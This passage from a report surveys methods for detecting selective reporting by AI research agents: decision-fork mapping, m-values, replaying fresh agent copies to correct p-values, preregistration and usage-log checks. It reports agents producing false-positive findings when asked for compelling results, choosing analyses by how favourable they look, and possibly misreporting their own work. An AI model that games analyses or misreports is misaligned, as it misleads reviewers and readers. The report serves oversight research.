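Reading the full log can also clear an agent of suspicion. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two papers written by agents, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on those negative results too early, which would also be a form of bias.

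### Mapping the choices in many analyses

A reviewer with one agent's log can see what that agent tried, but not which of its choices other analysts would have made differently. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that identifies such choices from a collection of finished analyses. A language model breaks each script and report into decisions and links each decision to the relevant lines. The tool then groups decisions that do the same thing under different names, and sorts the resulting options into forks. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst couldn't use both in one analysis.

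Balaji and colleagues tried this on 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football red-card data. ForkSCOPE found 3,946 decisions, which it reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Only 17 of these forks came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially. The method of calculating standard errors was the fork most closely associated with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. Nobody assigned the methods at random, so this association may not be causal.

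Someone who checks a paper against a plan may miss decisions that are clear only in the code. ForkSCOPE could recover about 64% of the decisions in the code from the AI reports alone, and about 53% from the human reports alone. Many of the missing decisions were probably in the text but too vague to recover without the code. Balaji and colleagues estimate that the reports left out 7% to 9% of decisions entirely. That estimate is fragile, because it roughly doubled when they used a different model to read the reports.

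The map is reliable for common choices and less so for rare ones. Ten runs on identical input produced between about 281 and 317 forks. When Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the whole map from scratch, the new map again contained all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. The two builds agreed about 85% of the time on whether decisions were equivalent, compared with 82% for two human raters. Mapping the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each.

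ForkSCOPE could show a reviewer which choices deserve attention, but it doesn't detect selection by itself. Its developers have tested it on only one dataset and haven't studied how reviewers use it. They designed the viewer to hide which option at a fork would raise or lower the result, so that people can't use the map to find an analysis that gives the result they want.

### With the data

Reviewers who have the data can compare the reported result with the results of other acceptable analyses. The m-value puts a number on this comparison:

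m = 2 × min{Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀]}

Here t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from a set of acceptable ones, and T(A) is the result of that analysis on the same data. The formula doubles the smaller of the two tail probabilities, as a two-sided p-value does. Suppose a reviewer runs 1,000 acceptable analyses and 12 give a result at least as high as the reported one. The upper tail probability is 0.012, so the m-value is 0.024. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the same set, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

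The 1,000 analyses are difficult to get. Miao and colleagues use agents to produce them and call this method Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they used the 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review. The whole set cost about $100, and reviewers can reuse it for any paper on the same question that uses the same data.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. About 121 of the m-values (13.5%) were below 0.05, compared with the 45 expected by chance. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the humans' and 16.7% of the agents' had m-values below 0.05. The researchers interpret these results as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

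There are at least two other explanations. One is that people try a wider range of methods than agents do. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents questions about stock trading that human teams had already answered, and the agents explored a narrower set of choices. If the same is true for immigration, honest human analyses will often look extreme next to the agents'. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced.

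The human analyses may also contain more errors. Miao and colleagues removed agents' analyses that failed the AI review, but they describe no such screening of the human ones. An analyst who ignores that the immigration figures vary only by country and year will get standard errors much too small and a Z-statistic much too far from zero. One human analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. A reviewer can't tell from the m-value alone whether that result came from selection, an error or a sound but unusual method.

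An unusual analysis may be the best one. In the brain-imaging example, an analyst who adjusted for the scanner's software version when nobody else did could get an outlying result that is correct. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the researchers chose that analysis, and they may have a good answer.

The m-value also depends on which agents produced the comparison set. *Inference after coding agents* points out that adding a persona with extreme anti-immigration views would make strongly negative results look more typical, even though the data and the reported analyses would be the same. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. When they rebuilt the set with OpenAI's Codex, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. Two unrelated classifications that each flagged 13.5% of the analyses would agree 77% of the time, so this is good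 evidence that the result doesn't depend on one company's model. It is weaker evidence of how much the result depends on the prompts.

A large m-value doesn't rule out selection. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9. Reports with Z-statistics of −4 and 2.5 would both be statistically significant, in opposite directions, and neither would have an m-value below 0.05, so an agent could select either result without it looking unusual.

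Gao and Xiao build their comparison set in a way that is close to preregistration and leaves less room for bias. One agent lists the choices that a published paper's authors could have made. A second rejects the invalid options and specifies how to test for significance before anyone has calculated an estimate. A third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth reviews the code before anyone reads the results.

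They applied the method to ten papers from a management journal, with 1,755 specifications in total, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. In the main analyses, between 22% and 100% of the valid specifications agreed with the published direction of the effect. The share that was also statistically significant was much lower, from 0% to 78%. In five of the papers, the authors had told readers that their results were robust, but their own data didn't support this.

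That doesn't show that those authors tried the alternatives and hid them. The percentages also depend on the second agent's judgement. In three of the papers, the agent rejected the choice behind the main result, and a reviewer would need to decide whether the agent or the authors were right.

### With the agent itself

A human team can't repeat a study without remembering how it came out, but a fresh copy of an agent can. *Inference after coding agents* uses this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results, and then adjusts the p-value. The method has four steps:

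1. Run the agent's final code on many random subsamples of the data.
2. Separate the subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
3. Give subsamples of each kind to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt.
4. Count how often the copies choose the same analysis.

If a is the share of copies that choose the analysis when it gives a favourable p-value, b is the share that choose it otherwise, and p is the reported p-value, then:

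corrected p = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

For example, suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. If 60% of the copies choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples and 25% choose it on the others, the corrected p-value is 0.069, which is no longer significant. If the two shares are equal, the p-value doesn't change.

The correction can matter a lot when the request is open-ended. In one test, agents were prompted to produce a compelling and defensible finding from data on an imaginary job programme that had no effect on any of its nine outcomes, each measured twice. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. Across the simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%. Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests themselves, but this didn't solve the problem because they had looked at the data before deciding which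 tests to count.

Agents don't always select in this way. The same researchers gave two agents data from a well-known minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time.

Replaying an agent is much slower than rerunning its code. Many of the tests used 240 replays per analysis, which would cost about $400 at the immigration experiment's price. Reviewers also need the same model, which the company may have withdrawn. If an agent rarely makes the same choice twice, the estimate will be imprecise.

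The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, because the copies compare written descriptions of their models and hypotheses. A reviewer who suspects an agent of misreporting its work can't assume this. Having a different model compare the code would help, though that model could also make mistakes.

### What a plan adds

None of these studies tested whether a plan helps reviewers detect selection, but there are good reasons to expect it would. A log with 100 models could show p-hacking, honest exploration or checks on one main result. If the plan names the main model and the decision rule, the reviewer can check whether the reported number came from that model and whether the paper labels the other models as exploratory. Software can do part of this by comparing the locked code with the code that produced the result.

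A preregistered plan should reduce the classifier's false alarms, which are its main weakness. If 20 in 100 papers had a selected result and the classifier caught 67% of them, 38% of its flags would be right at the 27% false-alarm rate it has without a plan. If a plan reduced that rate to 5% and the classifier still caught 67% of selected results, 77% of its flags would be right.

A plan also changes the meaning of a small m-value. If the agent fixed its analysis before it could read the data, it can't have chosen that analysis for its result on those data. A small m-value then means that the conclusion depends on an unusual choice, and readers should still know about that dependence. If the agent departed from its plan, the reviewer can calculate the m-value for both analyses. A change from 0.60 for the planned analysis to 0.03 for the reported one would need a convincing explanation.

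If a frozen plan settles every choice, there is no need to replay the agent. The agent runs the same analysis whatever the data look like, so a and b are equal and the p-value needs no correction for selection. *Inference after coding agents* acknowledges that specifying everything in advance would remove the problem, but objects that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. An agent can keep much of that flexibility by exploring one part of the data and testing its plan on another.

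ForkSCOPE is more useful before the study begins. A researcher could take the most contested forks from earlier analyses of similar data and check that the plan specifies a choice for each. That would address the gaps that Bakker and colleagues found in human plans, such as having no rules for outliers or missing data.

A plan can't rule out pre-hacking, which may leave nothing suspicious in the study's log.

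### What reviewers still can't see

All of these methods can miss work done outside the record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard. Even a detailed log covers only one workspace, so it can't show models that the agent or its user tried elsewhere. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

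Discarded projects are even harder to detect, as in the example of the twenty honest agents. Replaying the agent wouldn't help, because no single agent selected anything. The m-value might not help either, since each agent could have used the most common analysis on newly collected data.

Users can also reword the prompt after an unwelcome answer and submit only the second log. The replay method explicitly excludes this case by assuming that nobody changed the prompt after seeing the data.

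The company that hosts the model has records of how much the operator used it, and these can reveal some of these gaps. If the submitted logs account for $1.68 of use and the bill for the project is $33.60, the reviewer should ask about the remaining $31.92, which is enough for 19 more runs of the same size. This check wouldn't work if the operator had downloaded the model, and an operator could evade it by splitting the work between several accounts.

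### The minimum file

A reviewer who has to judge whether an agent selected its result should receive at least the following.

| Item | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The plan, with its code, decision rule and a date from an outside registry | Whether the reported analysis and conclusion follow the plan |
| A record of when the agent could first read the outcome data | Whether the plan really came first |
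| Every prompt, with the exact model version and settings | Whether the user asked for a particular answer, and whether a fresh copy of the agent makes the same choices |
| A complete log, written by software that the agent can't edit | Which analyses the agent ran and left out |
| The final code and the data, or supervised access if the data are confidential | Whether the result can be reproduced, and how it compares with other acceptable analyses |
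| An index linking each claim in the paper to the output behind it | Whether the evidence supports the claim, without searching the whole log |
| A list of deviations, with the planned result beside the reported one | Whether the changes affected the conclusion |
| A list of every run the operator started on the question, with the provider's usage total | Whether the paper is one of many attempts |

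Agents and the software that runs them can produce most of this automatically. The reviewer can begin by comparing the plan with the final code, which takes little effort, and save the m-value and the replays for papers where the comparison raises doubts or the stakes are high. The list of runs is the hardest item to verify, and an operator with something to hide has a reason to leave runs out of it.
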